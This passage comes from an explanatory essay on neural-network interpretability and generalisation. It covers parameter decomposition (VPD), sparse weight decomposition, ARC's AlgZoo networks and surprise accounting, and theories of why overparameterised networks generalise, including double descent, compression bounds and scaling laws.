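VPD also splits attention layers into subcomponents. The model's query and key matrices each hold the weights of all six heads in a layer, so a subcomponent can span several heads, and most do.

Language models usually have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In the second layer of this model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the token just before, but several others do the same to a lesser extent. Using the decomposition, the researchers traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent, which was important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key subcomponent, important on 99.8%. In several heads, these two match most strongly when the tokens are close together. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no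 visible difference. Anyone who studied the heads one by one would have mistaken this shared mechanism for several similar ones.

A more specific pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". The query subcomponent responds to linking verbs, and the key subcomponent responds to "it". The pair works mostly in one head and matches too broadly, so a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" several sentences earlier.

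### Two graphs for one pronoun

The researchers also built attribution graphs with subcomponents as the nodes. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction, first by removing all the others.

Six subcomponents on their own gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. Four of them carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and raise the scores of pronouns. The higher probability is a warning sign, because an explanation that outperforms the network must leave out something the network does. When an adversary could choose how much of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005.

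The researchers then repeated the search with the adversary included. They needed 150 subcomponents, and the adversary could lower the probability only to 0.443. The two routes remained but were a small part of the computation. Most of the other subcomponents probably suppress other predictions or support this one in ways that nobody has worked out.

The researchers suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that looks for subnetworks by removing everything else, though they tested only their own graphs. The six-part account is still useful, since the same six subcomponents also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with the six subcomponents found for "The prince lost his crown", the model predicted "his", which suggests that it uses male pronouns unless something contradicts them. Such a graph supports claims about which parts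 are enough to produce an output, but not about which parts the model needs.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If subcomponents are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable result. The researchers tested this with emoticons, faces typed in punctuation such as ":)". They wanted the model to finish every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", without changing how it uses colons elsewhere.

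Researchers found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but rarely to the same character in other contexts. Each subcomponent is a rank-1 matrix, which reads one direction and writes another. The researchers edited one of the six, keeping the direction it reads and replacing the direction it writes with the one that raises the score of "o". This made the model much more likely to produce the surprised face.

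They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. LoRA with 947 examples beat the hand edit, with fewer side effects near the emoticons and elsewhere in the text. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose the task because the model seemed to have subcomponents devoted to it, so the result shows that such an edit is possible in a favourable case. The hand edit needed no training examples, which could matter where examples are hard to get.

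### Limits and outside tests

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues say that their explanations are incomplete. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, but not the nonlinear functions between them, so the graphs can't replace the network. Rank is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, and some subcomponents still seem to do two unrelated jobs.

The method also takes a lot of computation. One shared transformer predicts the causal importances, and based on the dimensions the researchers list, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This transformer is not part of the model's own computation, but anyone who wants to know which 205 subcomponents matter on a new text has to run it or do a fresh search.

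Parameter decomposition also assumes that networks use few of their mechanisms at a time. This seems reasonable for knowledge about Kobe Bryant, but some mechanisms may work on almost every token. VPD can find such mechanisms, as the previous-token pair shows, though if two of them were always important together, the penalties would do little to make VPD separate them. A disposition that a chatbot learns in training and that shapes all its answers might be such a mechanism, but the test model was a plain text predictor without that training.

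Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, compared VPD with other methods by replacing a single MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small with each method's units. With its original training objective, VPD never came close enough to the original model's loss for a fair comparison, so they had to use a modified version. This isn't strong evidence against VPD, because they were promoting their own method and tested one matrix at a time, while VPD's inventors decomposed a whole model. It does suggest that VPD is hard to use without careful tuning.

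An alternative, sparse weight decomposition, approximates a matrix W by a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-1 unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method needs no predictor and very little data. In GPT-2 Small, it reached a low error after a few thousand tokens, while the other methods needed about a million. It also worked on a single matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model. At the same loss, the method's circuits for tasks such as choosing the right pronoun had fewer connections than those from transcoders or VPD.

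Counting connections favours this method, because the method directly limits the number of connections. A unit in a dense factorisation of the same matrix has 3,840 connections, however simple its function. Of these, 768 write to the dimensions of the residual stream, which are only one of many possible choices of axes.

Its units also only approximate the original weights. When Yan and colleagues allowed the factors a quarter of the matrix's original number of nonzero entries, the product differed from the matrix by about 40%, although the model's behaviour changed much less. Errors accumulate when the method replaces every matrix. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90, which the researchers reduced to 3.44 by retraining the nonzero values. This matched the loss of a sparse model trained from scratch and took less than 1% as much data. But retraining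 changes the network, so its circuits may not be the ones the original used.

All of these results come from systems far smaller than the ones people use, or from single parts of larger ones. VPD found about one subcomponent for every 2,800 weights. Kimi K3 is about 42,000 times the size of the model that VPD decomposed, so at that rate it would have about a billion subcomponents, though nobody knows whether the rate would hold. Even in the small model, the researchers traced only a few behaviours by hand and did not try to explain all 150 subcomponents involved in predicting one pronoun.

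## How small a network must be before it is fully understood

The 67-million-parameter network that VPD decomposed is still far too large for anyone to explain completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has therefore been studying much smaller networks. In January 2026 it released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They also put a lot of work into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

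### What ARC means by full understanding

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning its loss or accuracy as deduced from the weights. Running the network on 1,000 inputs and counting the mistakes is not mechanistic, because it assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that somebody tries. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate would change only for those 100 inputs, so with a million possible inputs it would be 0.0001. It could rise to 1 only if someone found a reason in the weights for the network to output 1 on the other inputs too.

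Mechanistic estimates can be poor. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, 10,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of the true value.

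The other way is surprise accounting, which measures how much of the network's performance still looks like a coincidence. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and a one-in-2,048 event has 11. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself, meaning the facts it includes without giving a reason, plus the surprise that remains once we know the explanation.

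ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* examines why a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. The same eight inputs feed the circuit's top and bottom halves, and a final gate combines the two halves' outputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
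|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is true for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Together, the patterns in the last row mean that the bottom half always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of the two is true in every case.

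ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. Roughly, if only one random network in a million would do as well as the trained one, training supplied about 20 bits. By this standard, a lookup table can fully explain a network that has only memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

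### Objections to the definition

The most obvious objection to this definition is that it doesn't require any person to understand the network. ARC expects the structure of large networks to be too complex for people, and says that an explanation may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, since an algorithm will read it. Such an explanation could give an excellent estimate of the network's accuracy without telling anyone what a particular weight does. ARC partly concedes this when it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". The definition does capture the strictest form of control, which is deducing from the weights alone how well a changed network would perform.

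ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although its researchers say their opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide their work. To rule out explanations that simply state the network's accuracy, ARC requires that the same explanation help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

Every estimate also assumes some distribution of inputs. That distribution is easy to specify for AlgZoo, whose inputs are random numbers from a bell curve, but no formula describes the text that people send to a chatbot. One ARC researcher, giving his own views in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, accepts that researchers will have to learn about real inputs from samples. He considers this safe because the world, unlike a trained network, has not been optimised to look good to developers. He adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem.

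Proof would be a stricter standard. With ARC's support, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter than checking every input but gave looser bounds. ARC concluded that proofs will not work for large networks, because they must allow for the worst case in every accidental interaction between parts. Someone making a mechanistic estimate instead assumes that parts are unrelated until a connection is pointed out. In the same way, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it.

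### Ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning they use the same weights at every step. At each step, every neuron receives the next number and the previous values of all the neurons. After the last number, a matrix turns the neurons' values into a score for each position. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d + d² + dn parameters.

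| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 neurons |

When there are only two numbers, a and b, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's handmade network finds it with two neurons, u and v:

- after reading a: u = ReLU(a), v = ReLU(−a)
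- after reading b: u′ = ReLU(b − u + v), v′ = ReLU(u − v − b)
- scores: u′ − v′ for the first position, v′ − u′ for the second

Since u − v always equals a, the first score is b − a and the second is a − b, so the smaller number always gets the higher score. For a = 3 and b = 1, the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained network works in almost the same way. ARC rescaled its neurons so that their input weights became 1 and −1. The second score minus the first is then pa − qb, where p and q are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the point (a, b) falls in. In four regions p and q differ, but the difference never changes the answer. The other two regions contain the line a = b, so p and q must be equal there for the answer to always be correct, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048.

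This mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers away from the line a = b by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between the boundary and the line, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. Because the random inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the network should fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. ARC needed only a handful of operations to make this estimate, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

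The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise. Checking the signs of the ten parameters accounts for 10 bits, and checking whether each of the four weights between the neurons is larger or smaller than 1 accounts for 4. Comparing p with q in the four easy regions adds another 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC finds it plausible that training supplied about as many bits, since training probably had to push p and q together. ARC did not measure this separately, so even for this small network the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

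Unlike in a language model, individual parameters in this network have complete explanations, which cover why each weight must have its sign and how far it could move before the network began to fail. But ARC found these explanations by checking the regions one at a time, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-parameter network applies 16 ReLUs at each of ten steps. Each ReLU can be on or off, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸, although far fewer may occur in practice.

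The 32-parameter network was already too deep for a satisfactory explanation of this kind. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to reduce the number of separate checks, and produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they fully understand the network, but say this is less clear than for the smaller one.

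### 432 parameters

In the largest of the three networks, ARC's researchers looked for neurons that depend on only a few others. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated pair, and neurons 6 and 7 depend almost entirely on that pair. When the network reads a new number x, the four neurons are updated approximately as follows:

- neuron 2 becomes neuron 2 + neuron 4
- neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)
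- neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x)
- neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − x)

All four start at zero. For the sequence 2, 5, 3 they take these values:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Neuron 7 plus the latest number also gives that number, here 2 + 3 = 5. Neuron 6 plus the latest number gives the largest so far with the previous number left out, which here is 3 because the 5 is missing. Neuron 1 does the same but leaves out the number before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

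ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions to build the handmade network, which has 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99%. But this explains only the handmade network. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of its neurons to those in the handmade version. The rules for the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors grow for neurons that depend on more of the others. Nobody could therefore use the rules to explain why the trained network's accuracy is 95.3% instead of, say, 90%.

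ARC has asked other researchers for a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests averaging the method's squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights. ARC would regard success as a major breakthrough, and full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, would be even harder.

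### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One found that the values of four neurons closely follow a simple formula, a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest, where the multipliers depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explains 99.2% of the variance in the neurons' values, though only about 95% for some subsets of inputs. But this reader had not studied large parts of the network and did not know how it keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

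Martin Keane found that setting every input except the two largest to zero raises accuracy to 100%, so the smaller numbers apparently cause the mistakes. Almost every ablation sharply reduced accuracy, which suggests that the network has no idle neurons. In Keane's account, the neurons' values move along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output matrix converts the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, helps determine whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

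A commenter asked Keane to estimate the accuracy, and pointed out that this would mean deducing such correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. Once these are known, the network is linear, so one can describe it with a separate matrix for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can take. This simplifies the network but does not yet give an estimate of how often it is right.

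ARC's later posts do not report a solution either. Its main success since then has been with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input. The method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after the ReLU is about 0.4. The method also tracks correlations between neurons and the most important departures from the bell curve.

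On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation. These networks have about 328,000 weights, some 760 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC could not explain, so size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Training can make particular complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the method does not identify which ones to follow. ARC hopes to collect hints about them during training, but the researcher who wrote about its open problems says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.

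### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small MLPs on logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

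The researchers tested two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and then tried to interpret its neurons as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed.

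Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, and one algorithm could match different groups of neurons. The researchers counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, which excluded explanations that differed only in their level of detail.

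The experiments covered tiny networks, a few logical functions and explanations made of true-or-false steps. In larger networks with richer behaviour, more tests might rule out more candidate explanations, but there are also far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Surprise accounting could also help choose between two explanations, since one may rely on fewer unexplained coincidences.

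### How hard the search is

A different limit is the time needed to find any good explanation. The XOR network has six hidden neurons, so there are only 64 sets of them to examine. If a circuit can be any subset of a network's connections, a network with 432 connections has about 10¹³⁰ possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues say that nobody can enumerate all circuits in a complex model, citing Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's work on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as testing one component at a time, which can miss components that matter only together.

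Hardness results usually show that no efficient method can solve every instance of a problem, which leaves open whether the networks that training produces are among the hard instances. Cryptography provides an extreme case. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program, including a neural network, so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its outputs reveal. Analysing the finished weights of such a network would be hopeless, so ARC's response is to record structure as it forms during training. Ordinary training does not deliberately scramble a network, but it isn't designed to keep the weights readable either.

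### From 432 parameters to billions

It may seem to follow that explaining a language model is hopeless. That inference needs four premises:

1. Serious attempts to explain the 432-parameter network have failed.
2. They failed because the methods are inadequate, not because too few people tried.
3. Larger networks are harder to explain than smaller ones.
4. Anything less than a full explanation would be of little use.

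This is a failure only by ARC's demanding standard, and few people have worked on the problem. ARC's researchers and Keane did learn a good deal about how the network works. But ARC's researchers had spent longer on this family than on any other in the collection, so a little more effort of the same kind seems unlikely to be enough.

The inference from small networks to large ones is weaker, as ARC's results on random networks show. The 432-parameter network may also be unusually hard to understand. It uses the same weights ten times in a row, which ARC expects to make recurrent networks much harder to analyse than MLPs. It also has only 16 neurons for a task that took 22 in ARC's handmade version, so each neuron may have to do more than one job. A larger network could have room for separate modules. VPD's results support this to some extent, because each token needed only about 2% of the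 subcomponents in use. But the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied had far more useful connections than parameters, so a larger network won't necessarily have a tidier mechanism.

ARC argues that because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, we practically have to understand these networks before we can fully understand a language model. AlgZoo is plausible as a test of methods, though a language model might find the second-largest number by a simpler procedure than a 16-neuron network does.

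Automated research could change how much work it takes to explain a network. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's experiments, stronger language models found adequate descriptions for more weights. ARC wants an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes about as much computation as the training itself, which would roughly double the total. ARC's challenge is a good test for automated research systems because people can check the accuracy of the estimates without reading an explanation. But a system could pass the test without making the network any clearer to people.

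### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

In 2025 and 2026, interpretability researchers debated whether anything less than a full explanation is useful. The ambitious side wants to understand networks completely. The pragmatic side accepts an explanation that leaves much of a network unexplained if it helps to predict or control the network's behaviour. ARC, which is on the ambitious side, released AlgZoo in response and criticised others on that side for trying to understand parts of enormous models instead of the whole of slightly complex ones.

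Pragmatists can argue that partial explanations already work for some purposes. Bushnaq and colleagues changed how a model finishes emoticons by editing a single subcomponent, without knowing what most of the others do. Pragmatists can also cite AlgZoo, since so much work on 432 parameters has not produced a full explanation, and the same effort might have solved a practical problem in a real model.

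Partial explanations are least reliable for rare failures, because the unexplained part of a network may contain the cause. ARC considers a case in which a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions are all true, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one example by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results. But this is valid only if the conditions are independent, and showing that requires knowing how the relevant parts of the model interact.

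ARC wants methods that could in principle estimate any property of any network, but it values them mainly for applications such as estimating the probability of rare events, where partial success would help. On random networks, its method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation, with an error of less than 30%. Nobody has yet done the same for a trained language model.

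## Why networks with so many parameters generalise

ARC's researchers could not explain why one network with 432 parameters is right 95.3% of the time. A more general question is why training so often produces networks that do well on new inputs. Someone could answer it without knowing what a particular network has learned, for example that a fish classifier relies on anglers' fingers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes not knowing what a trained model has learned from not knowing how it came to learn it. Theories of generalisation mostly address how models learn.

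### Networks that can fit anything

Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate the classical account with a buyer who sorts mangoes into good and bad by colour and softness. If the buyer considers only rules that draw a straight line through a chart of the two properties, a rule that sorts a hundred mangoes correctly will probably work on the next ones. If any curve is allowed, some curve will fit the first hundred mangoes however they tasted, so the fit is little evidence that the curve will sort other mangoes correctly. Theorists call the flexibility of a class of rules its capacity. They have proved that if the capacity is finite and there is enough data, then very probably every rule in the class has nearly the same error on new cases as on the training cases. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap.

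In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether limited capacity could explain the success of neural networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, then trained the same architectures again after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows accuracy without regularisers, which are techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise.

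| Network | Parameters | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

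Random labels have no relation to the images, so accuracy on new images fell to the 10% that guessing would give. But the networks still fit the training labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. A larger network memorised 95.2% of the random labels for more than a million images in 1,000 categories. Since the same architecture can fit both real and random labels, its capacity can't explain why it succeeds on new images in one case and fails in the other. Regularisers don't explain the success either, because Inception reached 85.75% accuracy on new images without two common ones and 89.05% with them.

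Memorising takes surprisingly few parameters. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. The first d weights turn each example into a single number z. Suppose three examples have z = 1, 2 and 3 and should produce the outputs 1, 0 and 1. This function fits them:

f(z) = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) + 2·ReLU(z − 2)

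The second neuron is off for the first example, and the third is off for the first two, so one can choose the output weights one at a time, each correcting the next example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in the experiment, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, and Inception has 16 times as many.

A perfect fit to noisy data causes a further problem for the classical account. Suppose a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new data. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, but no network can have an error below 10% on the new labels. The gap between the two errors is therefore at least 10 points, however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the classical theorems, which guarantee a gap close to zero, are still true but cannot apply to such networks because their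 conditions don't hold.

### Which solution gradient descent finds

When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, something other than the fit must determine which one training reaches. Zhang and colleagues looked at linear models, where one can calculate the answer. Suppose a neuron without a ReLU has a single training example, with the input (1, 2) and the target 5. Its weights fit the example if

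w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The pairs (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all satisfy this equation, as do infinitely many others. If the loss is the squared error, its gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) multiplied by the input (1, 2). Every step therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). From zero, with a step size of 0.05, the weights move as follows:

| Step | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
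| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 |

The weights always have the form (α, 2α), and α + 4α = 5 only if α = 1. The solution (1, 2) has the smallest norm, the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²). Its norm is 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). The same reasoning works for any linear model with more weights than examples. Researchers call this tendency towards small weights an implicit bias of the training method, because the loss does not penalise large weights.

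Small weights make the output less sensitive to the input. Moving the input by 0.1 in any direction changes the output by at most 0.22 if the weights are (1, 2), but by up to 0.5 if they are (5, 0). Some theorists therefore describe the implicit bias as a tendency to find the smoothest function that fits the data.

This preference depends on details that have nothing to do with the task. The starting point matters, as with neuron A in the background section, and gradient descent from (4, 0) ends at (4.2, 0.4). The units also matter. If the second input is recorded in units ten times smaller, the example becomes (1, 20) and gradient descent from zero finds weights of about 0.0125 and 0.249. These are equivalent to (0.0125, 2.49) in the original units, so the first input has almost no effect. For the new input (2, 0), the output is 2 with the original units and 0.025 with the new ones, although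 each solution has the smallest norm in its own units.

Zhang and colleagues found that the norm is a poor guide to generalisation in practice too. A linear model of this type, applied to similarities between images, fitted the labels of handwritten digits exactly and misclassified 1.2% of new digits. Applying a standard filter to the images beforehand halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. They called the norm explanation "only a very small piece of the generalization story."

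Networks with several layers also have a bias towards learning strong patterns before weak ones, which Simon and colleagues describe for networks without nonlinear functions. The simplest case has two weights in a row, a and b, whose product should equal the strength s of some pattern in the data. If both weights start at the same small value, very small gradient steps on half the squared error make the product u = ab grow at the rate 2u(s − u). Early growth is therefore exponential, and faster for stronger patterns. If u starts at 0.0001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.3 (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). By then, a pattern of strength 1 has reached only 0.14% of its final value, and it is not half learned until time 4.6. This order would help a network generalise if the weak patterns are mostly noise, but Simon and colleagues present that benefit as a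 hypothesis.

### Double descent

In the classical account, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises once it is flexible enough to fit noise. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues enlarged several kinds of model past the interpolation threshold, the point where a model fits its training data perfectly. The error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent.

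The one-equation example shows why extra parameters can help. If a model can use only the first input, which is 1, the only weight that fits the target is 5, and any error in the target changes that weight by the same amount. With the second input, the smallest norm that fits drops to 2.24. A third input, also equal to 2, lowers it to 1.67, with weights (0.56, 1.11, 1.11). A larger model includes all the solutions of the smaller one, so its smallest norm can only stay the same or fall. Whether its error on new data also falls depends on whether solutions with a small norm suit the task.

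Double descent also occurs outside neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces it with a linear model and traces it back at least to 1989. Some critics say that it partly reflects how researchers count parameters. Curth and others, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, measured the effective number of parameters in several simpler methods and recovered the classical curve, but did not examine deep networks.

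### Does a preference for simplicity settle the matter?

Wilson argues that generalisation in neural networks is less mysterious than it seemed. In his view, a good model can be extremely flexible as long as it has a soft preference for simple solutions, which makes complex ones less likely without ruling them out. His example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. If the penalty doubles with each power, a coefficient of 1 adds a penalty of 2 on x and 1,024 on x¹⁰. Like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, this polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly and still generalise when the data contain a pattern. It uses high powers to fit the noise, but fits simple data mainly with low powers.

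For a formal guarantee, Wilson uses a theorem about compression. Suppose that one can store a trained classifier in C bits, using a code chosen before seeing the data, and that it was trained on n examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has an error on new data at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels must contain about 166,000 bits, or 3.3 for each label, which is one of ten classes. The formula then gives a limit of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. Compressibility can therefore distinguish the two cases, which capacity could not. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used such methods to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions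 of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Researchers disagree about where the preference for simplicity comes from. Zhang and colleagues looked for its source in stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step. Wilson thinks the method's biases help but aren't necessary. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on all the data at once did nearly as well. In other experiments he cites, researchers drew random parameters until they found some with a low loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. His explanation is that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise take up far more volume than those that don't, because they tend to lie in regions with many flat directions.

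Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling these solutions simple makes the argument look stronger than it is. The classical theorems are about a whole class of functions, and they hold whether or not the world is simple. The newer accounts rely on a preference for individual functions with a small norm or a short description, and both properties depend on the choice of units or code. They know of no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function to generalisation. They accept the compression theorem, but point out that it is informative only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under a code chosen in advance, which is an assumption about the data.

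Once somebody has trained a network and found that it compresses well, the compression theorem can show that it will probably work on new data, but not why training on photographs produces compressible networks. Wilson argues that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards short descriptions, and cites experiments in support. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider other explanations, for instance that people collect and label data in ways that make the patterns simple, but don't endorse any. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased towards simplicity.

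### Scaling laws

Wilson notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than training examples, so a perfect fit to the training data is less of a concern for them. Their developers rely on scaling laws, formulas fitted to measurements. Simon and colleagues report that within one family of architectures, the loss on new text falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of data and the computation used in training. If the exponent for computation were −0.1, each tenfold increase in computation would multiply the loss by 0.79. Developers can therefore train several small models and predict the loss of a much larger one before training it.

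Nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. Proposed explanations include the geometry of the data, superposition, and tasks whose parts vary in importance according to a power law.

The loss also reveals little about particular abilities, because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.99. The model has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.00005. Someone could use a scaling law to predict the loss almost perfectly and not notice the new ability.

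A steady improvement can also look like a sudden one. If an answer consists of ten tokens and each must be right, the chance of a fully correct answer depends on the accuracy per token as follows:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an ability can seem to appear suddenly only because of the measure chosen, though genuine jumps are also possible. It adds that scaling relations cannot replace an understanding of mechanisms.

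### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

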